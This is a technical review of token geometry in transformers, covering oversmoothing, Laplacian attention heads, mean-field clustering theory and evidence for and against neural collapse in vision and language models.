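The patches differ partly because the image content differs at each location. Krishna Kumar trained linear decoders to rebuild each patch's starting vector, before the network adds position information, from the same patch's token in a later layer. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing zero everywhere. The scores for the small, base and large models were 0.66, 0.79 and 0.90 after the first layer, and 0.04, 0.05 and 0.14 after the last.

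A linear decoder can therefore recover little of the original patch from the final tokens, though it recovers more in the large model than in the others. This is compatible with Raghu and colleagues' earlier finding that final tokens resemble their own location most, because even a little remaining patch information can be enough to tell locations apart. The decoders also do not test for position information or for new features the network has computed about each region, either of which could account for much of the remaining spread.

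Keeping such differences helps the network because attention computes its weights from the tokens themselves. If all patches were identical, they would have identical keys, and the class token could only take a plain average of them. The class token can pick out the patches that show a dog and ignore the grass only if the two kinds of patches differ. Residual connections then carry these differences forward unless a later layer cancels them. In a model with a class token, cancelling them in the last layer would not lower the loss.

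Models trained without labels show how much the two kinds of token can differ. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) studied DINOv2 models with 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. These versions have register tokens, which belong to no patch and give the network a place to store information about the whole image. Lappe and Giese blocked part of the last layer's attention so that the class token could take information only from the patches or only from the registers, and they excluded the class token's own residual connection from the comparison.

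The patch-only output arranged images in almost the same way as the full output in the two smaller models, but not in the two larger ones. A classifier trained on the full output, with one example per ImageNet class, performed poorly on the larger models' patch-only output. Removing the registers would not solve the problem, because Lappe and Giese found a similar separation in large models without them, where the class token's residual connection carries the global information forward.

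DINOv2 does not train on class labels, so no theory predicts that its tokens should form a simplex. The experiment is still relevant because it shows that, in large models, the class token can draw on information that the patches do not supply in the last layer. The class token's geometry is therefore a poor guide to that of the patches, and even when the class token has collapsed, the average patch may not have.

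The patches also differ in how much information they hold about the whole image. According to earlier work that Lappe and Giese summarise, the unusually long patch tokens in DINOv2 hold more global information and less about position than ordinary patch tokens. These long tokens tend to appear where the local content is redundant, such as in a uniform background. A patch of plain sky may therefore reveal more about the image's class than a patch showing part of the object.

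## Does pulling an image's tokens together bring them closer to the simplex?

The tokens from all images of a class can meet at one corner of a simplex only if the tokens within each image become alike. Tokens must also be alike across images of the same class, and different classes must stay apart. Zhang and Papyan changed the attention heads of a vision transformer so that they could draw an image's tokens together more easily. The tokens then separated better by class, and accuracy rose. On ImageNet, however, accuracy peaked with only a few of the new heads, while plots of the tokens looked more like a simplex as more heads were changed. The experiments also don't show that the new geometry caused the gains.

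### Two kinds of collapse

Researchers call the merging of one input's tokens oversmoothing, or rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one. Suppose the patch tokens of each image merge into one vector. If that vector is the same for every image, the tokens can't help classify them. If every dog image ends at one vector and every cat image at another, the tokens have collapsed by class. The within-sequence variance can't distinguish these cases because it is zero in both.

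Attention tends to merge tokens because it computes weighted averages, and averages vary less than the values that go into them. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) states that attention multiplies the tokens' total deviation from their mean by at most a factor λ. If λ were 0.9 in each layer, at most about 28% of the deviation would remain after 12 layers and 0.6% after 48. Residual connections add each token's old vector back, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that they can slow this merging. It also argues that growing similarity becomes a problem only when the tokens lose too much of the information that distinguishes them.

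*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) surveys a mathematical theory of this process, including Rigollet's joint work with Geshkovski, Letrouit and Polyanskiy. The theory treats tokens as points on a sphere that attract each other, and depth as time. It leaves out the feed-forward steps and sets the query, key and value matrices to the identity, so the most similar tokens attract each other most strongly. In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at a single point. When attention is sharply focused, well-separated groups of tokens first tighten into clusters. These clusters can last for a time that grows exponentially with the sharpness before they merge.

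How fast tokens merge depends on where the network normalises them. Rigollet analyses the symmetrical case in which every pair of tokens has the same cosine. Late in merging, the gap between that cosine and 1 shrinks in proportion to e^(-2t) at depth t if the network normalises after each step, but only in proportion to 1/t² if it normalises before each step. Going from depth 5 to depth 10 would then shrink the gap by a factor of about 22,000 in the first design and 4 in the second. Vision transformers normalise before each step, so the theory predicts that their tokens merge slowly.

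This theory doesn't use class labels. The meeting point depends on where an image's tokens start, so two images of dogs can end at different points. Other weights could erase nearly all differences between inputs. Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, studies masked attention, where the first token attends only to itself. If every layer uses the same value matrix and that matrix has a single largest eigenvalue, the first token almost always ends in one of two opposite directions, whatever the input was. Earlier researchers had conjectured that all later tokens end there too when the eigenvalues are positive and distinct. Yi disproves this with a two-token example in which 38% of 20,000 random starts ended elsewhere, and also constructs three tokens that stay at least 90 degrees apart. These stable positions need not correspond to classes, because the weights determine them.

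Training can change where the tokens end up. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which the attention weights are fixed and training adjusts only the feed-forward steps, with a penalty on large parameters. In the best solution for a deep network, attention clusters the tokens in the early layers, and they stay clustered through the middle layers because moving them would add to the penalty. In the last layers, the feed-forward steps can move them away from the cluster to lower the loss. The final arrangement therefore depends on the task as well as on attention.

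*Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?* compares the theory with four sizes of GPT-2, one BERT model and two ALBERT models, which apply the same layer repeatedly. Tokens clustered with depth in every trained model, but not in an ALBERT model with random weights. In the smaller ALBERT, nearly all pairs of tokens ended with a cosine above 0.9, but fewer than 30% did in the larger one after 48 layers. If tokens only attracted each other, an energy measure should rise at every step, but it fell at least once in every trained model, which suggests that some layers push tokens apart. This agrees with *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, which finds that oversmoothing is not inevitable and depends on the eigenvalues of the value and projection weights. The cosines in the first paper are uncentred, so a component shared by all tokens could account for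 some of the similarity.

Whether merging tokens does harm depends largely on which tokens share a label. *ParaFormer* (2025) studies transformers that classify the nodes of a graph, where each node is a token with its own label, so merging tokens also merges classes. When the depth of a standard transformer varied, its accuracy closely followed the average distance between the final node vectors. The tokens of an image all share one label, so merging them at the output need not reduce accuracy. Merging them too early can reduce it, because attention relies on the differences between patches. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction* cites work in which countering oversmoothing significantly improved vision transformers.

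### How a Laplacian head works

Let X be a matrix with one token per row, P the head's attention weights, and W the product of its learned value and output matrices. A standard attention head adds PXW to the tokens. A Laplacian head instead adds (I − P)XW, where I is the identity matrix, so it applies W to the difference between each token and the attention-weighted average of the tokens. This requires no additional parameters. The name comes from graph theory, where I − P is the Laplacian of a network with link weights P.

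For example, three tokens could be the numbers 1, 3 and 8, with W also a single number. If every token attends equally to all three, the weighted average for each is 4, and subtracting it from the tokens gives -3, -1 and 4.

| Head | W | New tokens | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.5 | 3, 5, 10 | Mean rises from 4 to 6, gaps stay the same |
| Laplacian | -0.5 | 2.5, 3.5, 6 | Mean stays at 4, gaps halve |
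| Laplacian | 0.5 | -0.5, 2.5, 10 | Mean stays at 4, gaps grow by half |
| Laplacian | -1 | 4, 4, 4 | All tokens merge |

A Laplacian head moves each token towards its weighted average when W is negative and moves the tokens apart when W is positive. The architecture allows both, so any smoothing in a trained model comes from the values that training gave W.

Attention can also make the smoothing selective. Suppose two tokens with values 1 and 3 attend equally to themselves and each other, while a third with value 8 attends only to itself. The weighted averages are then 2, 2 and 8, and a Laplacian head with W = -0.5 produces 1.5, 2.5 and 8, which brings the two similar tokens closer together without moving the third. In an image, the patches of a dog could merge while remaining distinct from the patches of grass.

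Zhang and Papyan argue that standard transformers cannot directly control the spread within a sequence. In the table, the attention head leaves the gaps unchanged but makes them smaller relative to the mean. For long vectors, the tokens therefore point in more similar directions once the network normalises them. Two standard heads can also reproduce a Laplacian head exactly. If each token attends only to itself in one head, with W = -0.5, and equally to all three tokens in the other, with W = 0.5, the result is again 2.5, 3.5 and 6. Laplacian heads therefore need less computation for an operation that standard heads can already perform, and may make it easier to learn.

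Ravuri and Lawrence (2025) had already tested nearly the same change in *Transformers as Unrolled Inference in Probabilistic Laplacian Eigenmaps*. They replaced P with P − I, which differs from that change only by a sign that the learned weights can absorb. Validation results improved for a small language model trained on Shakespeare and for a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, though the vision transformer reached only about 26% accuracy. A GPT-2 model with about 125 million parameters also converged slightly faster.

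Ravuri and Lawrence also show that smoothing can produce class structure without any training. They treated each MNIST image as one token and passed many images together through eight transformer blocks with hand-set weights. The images formed tight clusters by digit, because images of the same digit tend to look alike. Smoothing by similarity groups tokens by class when similar tokens tend to share a label. This may not hold for patches of photographs, since grass in a dog picture may look more like grass in a horse picture than like the dog.

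### Accuracy on images

Zhang and Papyan used DeiT-3, a training recipe and family of vision transformers for image classification. They made 0, 3, 6, 9, 11 or all 12 of the attention heads in each layer of their model, ViT-B, Laplacian and otherwise kept the recipe the same. The recipe uses stochastic depth, which randomly skips blocks during training, and they tried skip probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. For each dataset, the table shows results at the probability that gave the unmodified model its best accuracy, as averages over repeated runs with standard deviations.

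| Laplacian heads per layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.35 ± 0.16 | 75.12 ± 0.46 | 81.45 ± 0.08 |
| 3 | 95.38 ± 0.17 | 75.81 ± 0.14 | 82.73 ± 0.19 |
| 6 | 95.36 ± 0.10 | 76.39 ± 0.26 | 82.70 ± 0.02 |
| 9 | 95.76 ± 0.30 | 76.80 ± 0.39 | 82.47 ± 0.08 |
| 11 | 95.88 ± 0.14 | 76.83 ± 0.26 | 82.40 ± 0.12 |
| 12 | 95.86 ± 0.10 | 77.04 ± 0.40 | 82.32 ± 0.07 |

The gains on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are much larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, three or six Laplacian heads made no measurable difference, and only nine or more gave the improvement of about half a point.

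On ImageNet, by contrast, most of the gain came with the first three Laplacian heads. Accuracy then fell with every further increase in their number, ending 0.41 points below the peak. Each drop was small, but the total was about twice the larger of the two standard deviations. The decline occurred only when training skipped blocks with probability 0.4. At lower probabilities, accuracy rose almost steadily with the number of Laplacian heads.

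### What happened to the tokens

Zhang and Papyan split the variance of the final tokens into between-class, within-class and within-sequence parts. With more Laplacian heads, the within-sequence share fell sharply and the between-class share rose substantially.

Since these are shares of a total, comparing the within-class part with the between-class part is more informative. With zero, three or six Laplacian heads, the within-class part was much larger, so images of the same class differed from each other more than the classes did. With more Laplacian heads, the two parts became nearly equal. The networks must also have learned to place images of the same class closer together, relative to the distance between classes, because pulling an image's tokens towards their plain average does not move that average and so cannot produce this change.

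The tokens were still far from collapse. If the within-class and between-class parts are equal, a typical image mean lies as far from its class mean as the class means lie from the overall centre. The trace ratio is then about 1 for the image means, and higher if all tokens are counted separately. The small MNIST transformer reached a ratio of about 0.02 on its classifier's input. Zhang and Papyan write that the image means "converged to Neural Collapse", but these proportions support only the claim that they moved towards it.

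On ImageNet, the average cosine between two tokens of the same image, a measure of smoothing, stayed low in every layer of the standard model. With more Laplacian heads, it rose faster from layer to layer and reached higher values in the deeper layers. Zhang and Papyan also found that the ratio of the length of an image's mean token to the spread of its tokens around that mean was higher in all the models with Laplacian heads than in the standard model.

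The second measurement adds little to the first, because if the tokens have equal lengths and the ratio of mean to spread is s, their average cosine is about s²/(1 + s²). A ratio of 2, for example, corresponds to a cosine of 0.8. Both numbers would also rise if all images came to share one large component, so they show that the tokens of an image became more alike, but only the variance split and the plots contain information about classes.

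In the simplex projection plots for CIFAR-10, the standard model's tokens form overlapping clouds, while those of the model with 12 Laplacian heads form separate clusters near the corners of the triangle. Zhang and Papyan report that this structure became clearer as the number of Laplacian heads increased, and they show such plots for all three datasets. The plots cannot show whether all the class means are at equal angles to one another. Zhang and Papyan also plot the numerical measures for NC2, NC3 and NC4 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

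DeiT-3 classifies from a class token, so tighter clusters of patch tokens in the last layer cannot by themselves make the network more accurate. If smoothing improves accuracy, it must do so in earlier layers, where the class token still collects information from the patches, or by changing the class token itself.

### Does the geometry explain the accuracy?

The ImageNet results suggest that a clearer simplex does not always come with higher accuracy. Going from 3 to 12 Laplacian heads made the simplex structure in the plots clearer but lowered accuracy from 82.73% to 82.32%. If the variance split on ImageNet follows the pattern described above, images of the same class still differ more than the classes do in the most accurate model.

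The decline may also come from the choice of regularisation. Zhang and Papyan chose the probability of skipping blocks to suit the unmodified model. This is a fair way to test whether Laplacian heads improve on that model, but it is less fair for ranking the modified models against each other, because a model with 12 Laplacian heads may work best with less regularisation. This would fit the results at the lower probabilities, where accuracy rose almost steadily with the number of Laplacian heads. Comparing each model at its own best probability would show whether the peak at three heads is real.

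In another arrangement of the heads, the first half of the layers used only Laplacian heads and the second half only standard ones. In two others, the two types of layer alternated. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for two of the three probabilities of skipping blocks.

| Arrangement | Probability 0.1 | Probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard heads only | 79.39 | 81.54 |
| Laplacian layers first, then standard layers | 80.66 | 82.42 |
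| Alternating, starting with a standard layer | 80.46 | 82.39 |
| Alternating, starting with a Laplacian layer | 80.86 | 82.65 |

Using Laplacian heads only in the first half of the network raised accuracy by 0.88 points at the higher probability, about the same as using them in every layer. The gain therefore doesn't require Laplacian heads near the output, where they would presumably affect the final simplex most directly. Zhang and Papyan do not report the geometry of these models, so their final tokens may have collapsed anyway.

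### Language models and training without labels

Laplacian heads also helped in tasks where the tokens of an image or text should not all merge. Zhang and Papyan trained language models with 561 million parameters and 20 layers of 10 heads each. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 23.93% with standard heads to 30.09% with nine Laplacian heads per layer.

Most of that gain came from multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 31.03% to 47.12% with five Laplacian heads. Guessing gives 25%, and the standard model's score had a standard deviation of 4.29 points, so the baseline is weak and unstable. On GSM8K, which contains math word problems, the standard model scored 22.29% and the modified ones between 21.91% and 24.00%. The best modified model scored 14.63% on HumanEval, a programming test, against 11.59% for the standard model.

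Smoothing was milder in text, where the vectors of one sequence mostly belong to different classes. An average of 547.7 directions accounted for 99% of the variance within a text in the standard model, compared with 430.4 in the model with only Laplacian heads. The between-class share of the variance also rose, so vectors with the same next token became easier to tell from the rest.

Zhang and Papyan also trained small vision transformers with DINO, a method that uses no class labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the resulting representations and another linear layer to label each region of a photograph.

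| Laplacian heads per layer (of 6) | ImageNet accuracy | Region labelling score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.55 | 29.81 |
| 1 | 72.07 | 30.73 |
| 3 | 72.98 | 31.70 |
| 5 | 72.98 | 32.27 |
| 6 | 72.30 | 29.64 |

The region score measures how well predicted and true regions overlap. Labelling regions requires patches of different objects to differ, so merging them completely would ruin the score. The score rose with up to five Laplacian heads and fell slightly below the standard model's when all six were Laplacian. With five Laplacian heads, the tokens also varied in fewer directions, yet plots of their main directions showed sharper object boundaries. This fits selective smoothing, in which patches of the same object move closer together while different objects stay apart.

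These results weaken the case that the simplex explains the gains in image classification. Laplacian heads also improved the representations learned by DINO, which trains without labels that could define the simplex's corners. The heads may help for a more general reason, such as easier training or cleaner separation of objects, and the clearer simplex may be a by-product in models trained with labels.

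### Experiments that could separate the causes

Replacing P with I − P both gives each head a direct path from a token to its own update, XW, and subtracts the weighted average, PXW. A control model could use heads that add only XW. These heads would keep the direct path but couldn't smooth, because they process each token separately. If they raised accuracy as much as Laplacian heads do, smoothing would not be the cause of the gain.

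A second experiment could vary smoothing and architecture independently. It would train a low-spread and a high-spread version of both the standard and the Laplacian model, using a penalty on within-sequence variance to control the spread. If smoothing causes the gain, the two low-spread models should be more accurate. If the heads matter for another reason, the two Laplacian models should be more accurate. The penalty would have to act on the middle layers, where the patches can still affect the class token.

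Neither experiment would isolate the effect of the simplex, because tokens can become alike within each image without the class means moving to equal angles. A first step would be to measure NC1 and NC2 on the class token alone in the models that Zhang and Papyan have already trained. If Laplacian heads left the class token's geometry unchanged, a better simplex at the classifier's input could not explain their higher accuracy. If the geometry did improve, a further experiment would have to rearrange the class means while keeping the heads and the spread within images fixed.

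## Do language transformers form the simplex?

Language models that predict the next token do not form a simplex over their vocabulary. Ordinary models cannot, because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the representations have dimensions. Representations that share a next token also stay widely spread. Text classifiers with a few classes could collapse, but published measurements of them are scarce. Small transformers trained on toy languages do move towards a simplex, after grouping their inputs by meaning. Researchers disagree about why the spread remains in real language models. Training may have stopped before collapse finished, or predicting text may require the spread.

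### Text classifiers with few classes

A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative can meet all four conditions for collapse. Two classes need only one dimension, the classes can be the same size, the text normally determines the label, and researchers can train the model for as long as they like.

However, two classes cannot test the angles of a simplex. On film reviews, Súkeník and colleagues found that deeper transformers had tighter classes and a closer match between weights and class means, but they trained these small models from scratch for thousands of epochs. In practice, people usually build a text classifier by fine-tuning, which means briefly training a pretrained model on the new labels.

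Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, fine-tuned BERT, a transformer pretrained to fill in missing words. They used four two-class tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, whether two sentences mean the same, and whether one sentence follows from another. They trained for 10 epochs with AdamW and counted how often classifying by the nearest class mean gave a different result from the network's own prediction. The two differed less often in deeper layers.

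This is limited evidence of collapse. Ben-Shaul and Dekel measured only NC4, the least demanding of the four parts, and they left out BERT's final layer, whose output goes to the classifier. They also padded every text to 32 tokens to give all the features the same size, so they apparently computed distances using whole sequences of token vectors rather than one vector per text.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) measured NC1 directly while BERT learned to detect toxic comments (the CivilComments dataset) and to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another (MultiNLI). It found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps. The NC1 values on training and held-out texts were within a factor of ten of each other. Complete collapse would have brought the training value close to zero, while mistakes on new texts would have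 kept the held-out value higher.

Text itself doesn't prevent collapse, since the collapse measures fell towards zero on four text datasets, two of news articles and two of reviews, in *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2023). BERT's result is more likely due to short training, although AdamW could also contribute. MultiNLI has three classes, enough for a meaningful test of equal angles, but the BERT study reports only NC1 for it.

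### Next-token prediction on simple stories

Wu and Papyan ran the first systematic test of collapse in next-token prediction. They tested 30 architectures with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, combining six widths (64 to 1,024 numbers per token) with five depths (1 to 12 layers). They trained each one on TinyStories for 1, 3 and 10 epochs, with weak and strong weight decay.

The 29,233 token classes outnumbered the dimensions by 457 to 1 in the narrowest models and by 29 to 1 in the widest, so no model could form a simplex. The study tested whether the models came closer to the parts of neural collapse that were still possible.

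Spread within classes fell with model size (more with width than with depth), longer training and stronger weight decay. However, Wu and Papyan measured this spread with their modified CDNV, which also falls when the representation vectors get longer. Recomputing the standard CDNV for the same models would show how much of the drop remains.

The class means also came closer to hyperspherical uniformity. Wu and Papyan scaled the centred means to length one, took the logarithm of the inverse distance between each pair, and examined the average and variation of these logarithms across pairs. These values improved more steadily than the angles did.

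Greater width alone can produce part of this improvement. For random directions, the standard deviation of these logarithms is about 18% of their mean size in 64 dimensions and about 4.5% in 1,024. Moving from the narrowest to the widest model would therefore make the distances four times more uniform by this measure even if the class means were random. Width cannot explain why longer training at a fixed width also improved uniformity.

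The classifier's weights were not aligned with the class means, and alignment barely improved with scale. Wu and Papyan did not centre the weights before computing the cosines, so a harmless component shared by all the weights could explain some of the misalignment.

*Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) reports a different pattern in language models trained to reduce social bias. The distance between weights and class means was the only collapse measure that fell as expected, while the others were unstable. The paper therefore replaces class means with weights in the formulas for spread and spacing, and gets more consistent results. But the new measure of spread no longer shows on its own how well the classes are separated, because halving every representation and doubling every weight cuts it to one sixteenth without changing any of the scores.

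In Wu and Papyan's experiments, larger and longer-trained models also agreed more often with the nearest-mean rule. Agreement was far above chance, but with 29,233 possible answers, chance is a very low bar. The models therefore moved towards several parts of the pattern without reaching it. (Wu and Papyan also linked most of these measures to lower validation loss, including among models of the same size.)

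### Toy languages with one label per context

TinyStories breaks all four conditions at once, so it cannot show which one prevents collapse. *Structure Before Collapse* describes experiments with invented languages in which every context has exactly one next token. The paper argues that much of real training resembles this case, because a long passage almost never appears twice with different continuations. Standard theory predicts a simplex in this case, with vectors that reflect only the next token, but real language models clearly represent similarities of meaning.

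The first language has eight labels, made from two colours and four shapes. Each input contains a unique identification number, a shade and a variant. If the shade is "dark red" and the variant is "small circle", the correct next token is "red circle". There are 800 inputs, 100 for each label. The transformers had one to eight layers, represented each token with 4 to 64 numbers, and trained for 10,000 epochs. A simplex with eight classes requires seven dimensions, so the wider models could meet all the conditions for collapse.

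The experiment compares the inner products between all final vectors with two ideal tables. In the table for meaning, a pair of inputs scores 2 if they share both colour and shape, 1 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. In the table for labels, a pair scores 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. A perfect match with the meaning table would put "red circle" closer to "red square" than to "blue square", while a perfect match with the label table would put all three equally far apart.

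Early in training, the vectors matched the table for meaning, with correlations close to 1 in some models. Later, they matched it less and the label table more, especially in the larger models. NC1 fell during training, as NC2 generally did, so the vectors did move towards the simplex.

The correlations have a narrow range because the two tables overlap. Inputs with the same label always share both attributes, so even a perfect eight-class simplex would have a correlation of 0.71 with the table for meaning. To remove this overlap, the researchers repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels. Similarity by meaning again rose early and weakened later.

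The other two languages are closer to real ones, and their collapse was less complete:

- The second uses simple sentences. Ten classes of subject and ten classes of verb jointly determine which of 100 kinds of object comes next, and some kinds are much more common than others. Because of this imbalance, the paper uses the SELI geometry as the target instead of a simplex. The vectors moved towards it, and the grouping by meaning weakened. Some similarity between inputs with different labels remained after 10,000 epochs, which the paper attributes to the unequal label frequencies.
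- The third uses nested brackets to mark a tree, and the position of a word in the tree decides whether it controls the next token. Groups based on meaning formed later than in the first language and were still faintly visible at the end, especially in models with 8 or 16 numbers per token. A model with 8 cannot form a simplex for this language's 16 labels at all.

### Why meaning comes first

A simplified model in the same paper, which has no attention, explains the order. It represents an input by adding one learned vector for each of its features and scaling the sum to length one. Half of all inputs in the colour language are red, so the vector for "red" receives updates from 400 inputs, while the vector for an identification number receives updates from only one.

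For m inputs per label, the first training step changes the class representations approximately in proportion to

W(I + m·BᵀB)

Here W holds the classifier's weights, fixed at a simplex, and B records which attributes each label has. The identity matrix I moves each input towards its own label. BᵀB counts the attributes that two labels share, so this term also moves "red circle" and "red square" in similar directions. With 100 inputs per label, the BᵀB term is much stronger than the identity term.

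Later, the vectors for individual inputs can correct what the shared features got wrong. The paper assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss and proves that the final vectors then form a simplex. Without scaling to length one, the model keeps its groups based on meaning. Neither part of the argument covers a full transformer. But unlike the unconstrained features model, it accounts for the fact that inputs made of the same pieces cannot move independently at first.

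### How large the spread is in real language models

Abrahao examined 14 pretrained models from three families, GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. He ran them on Wikipedia articles and grouped the vectors by the token that came next, leaving out tokens that occurred fewer than 50 times. He then used a clustering algorithm to sort these tokens into ten broad categories.

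The table shows the three parts of the variance in six of the models. One part is the variance among vectors with the same next token, which differ because their contexts differ. The last column divides this part by the sum of the other two, which gives the trace ratio with tokens as classes.

| Model | Same next token | Between tokens of a category | Between categories | Trace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
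| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% | 2.2 |
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 4.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.8% | 10.5% | 9.8% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% | 5.5 |

In 13 of the models, differences in context accounted for 79 to 91% of the variance, while differences between broad categories accounted for only 4 to 12%. GPT-2 XL is an outlier whose category means lie almost on one line. By comparison, the small MNIST transformer reached a trace ratio of about 0.02, so the language models are far from collapse.

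The shares showed no consistent trend with model size. If the spread arose only because the models were too small, larger models should have less of it. The shares also stayed similar when Abrahao used more text, raising the number of tokens from about 500 to about 25,000.

Comparison with other studies is limited because Abrahao took the vectors from the second-to-last layer, where later positions can still draw information from them. Some of the spread may therefore help predict later tokens, and the last layer could remove part of it.

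### Why predicting text can require spread

Suppose a model has to predict whether "he" or "she" comes next in two equally common contexts. In the first, "he" follows 70% of the time and "she" 30%. In the second, the proportions are reversed. To get both sets of probabilities right, the model must give the contexts different vectors, which we can place at 1 and -1 on a line.

Of the vectors followed by "he", 70% are at 1 and 30% at -1, so their mean is 0.4. The mean for "she" is -0.4. The total variance is 1 and the variance between the two class means is 0.16, so 84% of the variance lies within the classes, even though the model predicts perfectly. Moving the two vectors closer together or farther apart does not change this share.

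The share within classes falls to 36% with proportions of 90% and 10%, and it can fall to zero if each context fully determines the next token. Uncertainty about the next token can produce shares as large as those Abrahao measured. But the example is far simpler than real text, so uncertainty may not account for all of the measured spread.

Abrahao proves a related lower bound for a category of two tokens. Let h be the model's vector and u the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors. If the next token is one of these two, the model gives the first one a probability q that depends on u·h through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Let q̄ be the average of q over contexts, and let I be the information that context gives about the choice, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from q̄. The proof has three steps:

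1. The information is limited by how much q varies: I ≤ Var(q) / (q̄(1 − q̄)). If context never changes the probability, both sides are zero.
2. The logistic curve is never steeper than 1/4, so the variance of q is at most one sixteenth of the variance of u·h.
3. If u has length at most R, the variance of u·h is at most R² times D, the total variance of the vectors in the category.

Together these give

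D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R².

In the example with 90% and 10%, q̄ is 0.5 and I is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). The bound requires u·h to have a variance of at least 1.47. The true variance is 4.83, because the model's score gap has to be about 2.2 in one context and -2.2 in the other.

### What the proof does not cover

The variance D includes the distance between the vectors for "he" and those for "she". If context fully determined the pronoun, all the "he" vectors could be at one point and all the "she" vectors at another, and the bound would still hold. The bound rules out placing all the category's vectors at a single point. Individual tokens can still collapse, so this proof does not fully support the title of Abrahao's paper.

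The bound also depends on the length of the weights. Doubling the weights cuts the required variance to a quarter, so the bound sets no minimum for a ratio such as NC1. The two-context calculation gives a stronger reason to expect spread within a single token's class, but it applies only when the contexts leave the next token uncertain.

The bound is a conjecture for categories of more than two tokens. Abrahao expects it to weaken roughly with the square of the number of tokens, so for 500 tokens it would be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker than for two. That is too weak to predict how much spread a model needs.

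### Is the spread stored information?

Abrahao interprets the leftover variance as stored information rather than unfinished collapse. If he is right, representations should be more spread out in categories where context matters more for choosing the token. He tested this in four models, grouping tokens in four ways, including by part of speech.

The spread between token means within a category rose with this information in all 16 combinations, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.85 when there were more than ten categories. When tokens were grouped by part of speech, the information measured in one model also predicted the spread in each of the others, with a median correlation of 0.76. The result is therefore unlikely to come only from computing both quantities from the same network.

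However, the spread between token means makes up only 4 to 13% of the total variance. The spread among vectors with the same next token is by far the largest part, and it showed no consistent relationship with the information. Abrahao suggests that this part also stores context for other predictions. That is plausible, but the correlations support the storage interpretation only for the spread between token means.

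He also checked a form of the bound on 286 pairs of tokens, and it held for every pair. This confirms the calculations but is not independent evidence, since the inequality must hold for any such pair. The variance of u·h was typically 21 times the minimum set by the bound, so the bound accounts for only a small part of its size.

### The shape that broad categories form

A simplex could still appear at a coarser level, with one corner for each broad category. Abrahao gives a theoretical reason to expect the categories' average weight vectors to have unequal lengths, rather than the equal lengths of a simplex. Weight decay penalizes every token's weight vector, so lengthening a category's average vector adds to the penalty for each of its tokens. The penalty on the average is therefore three times as strong for a category of 300 tokens as for one of 100.

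With only two categories, the loss depends on the difference between their average weight vectors. With the smallest weights that produce a given difference, the 300-token category's vector is a third as long as the other's. This derivation can only be an approximation, because it assumes that the choice of token within a category does not depend on context, which Abrahao's own measurements contradict.

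Abrahao tested four models and found that categories with more tokens tended to have shorter average weight vectors in all 24 combinations of model, text sample and number of categories. The effect was much weaker than the formula predicts, and the models were trained with AdamW, which does not apply the penalty in the form the theory assumes. More frequent categories also pointed in more opposite directions, but no more so than shuffled categories with tokens of similar frequency. An average cosine close to the simplex value would not be evidence of a simplex either, because centring alone produces it.

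### How category structure changes during training

If language models were approaching collapse, their class structure should become clearer as training continues. Abrahao tested this on checkpoints of Pythia models and of an OLMo-2 model with about one billion parameters. The table shows the share of variance that lies between broad categories.

| Stage | Pythia | OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 3% | 0.2% |
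| Early peak | 15–21% | 20.1% |
| Later low point | About 6% | 8.3% |
| End of main training | About 5–11% | 10.8% |

In Pythia, the share began to rise within the first 64 training steps and peaked within the first thousand. It then fell, and later recovered by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of six model sizes. It recovered only slightly in the largest model, and in Pythia-1B it ended even lower. In OLMo-2, the share reached its low point after 21 billion tokens of text, rose to 12.4% by 1.3 trillion, and fell to 10.8% by 4 trillion.

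Abrahao set four criteria before analysing the trained versions of OLMo-2, and the results met three. The fourth required the standard CDNV to end at no less than 1.3 times its early minimum, but it ended at 1.21 times.

The way he formed the categories could exaggerate the recovery. He clustered the token means of the final model and applied the same categories to earlier versions, so the categories fit the final model best. But grouping by part of speech, which involves no clustering, gave the same pattern in OLMo-2, with a peak of 12.8%, a low of 5.0% and a recovery to 8.4%.

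The models kept improving at prediction while the proportion of variance between categories fell, which is hard to reconcile with steady progress towards collapse. The categories did not necessarily move closer together, since the proportion may have fallen because the spread due to context grew. The result fits the view that models first learn coarse distinctions and then use more of their variance for context, although no experiment has changed the amount of contextual information and measured the effect.

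### Where toy and real models disagree

In the first toy language, a simplex replaced groups based on meaning. In most of the real models, category structure weakened and then partly returned. One study measures the match with an ideal table and the other measures a share of variance, which could explain the contrast, but so could differences in training.

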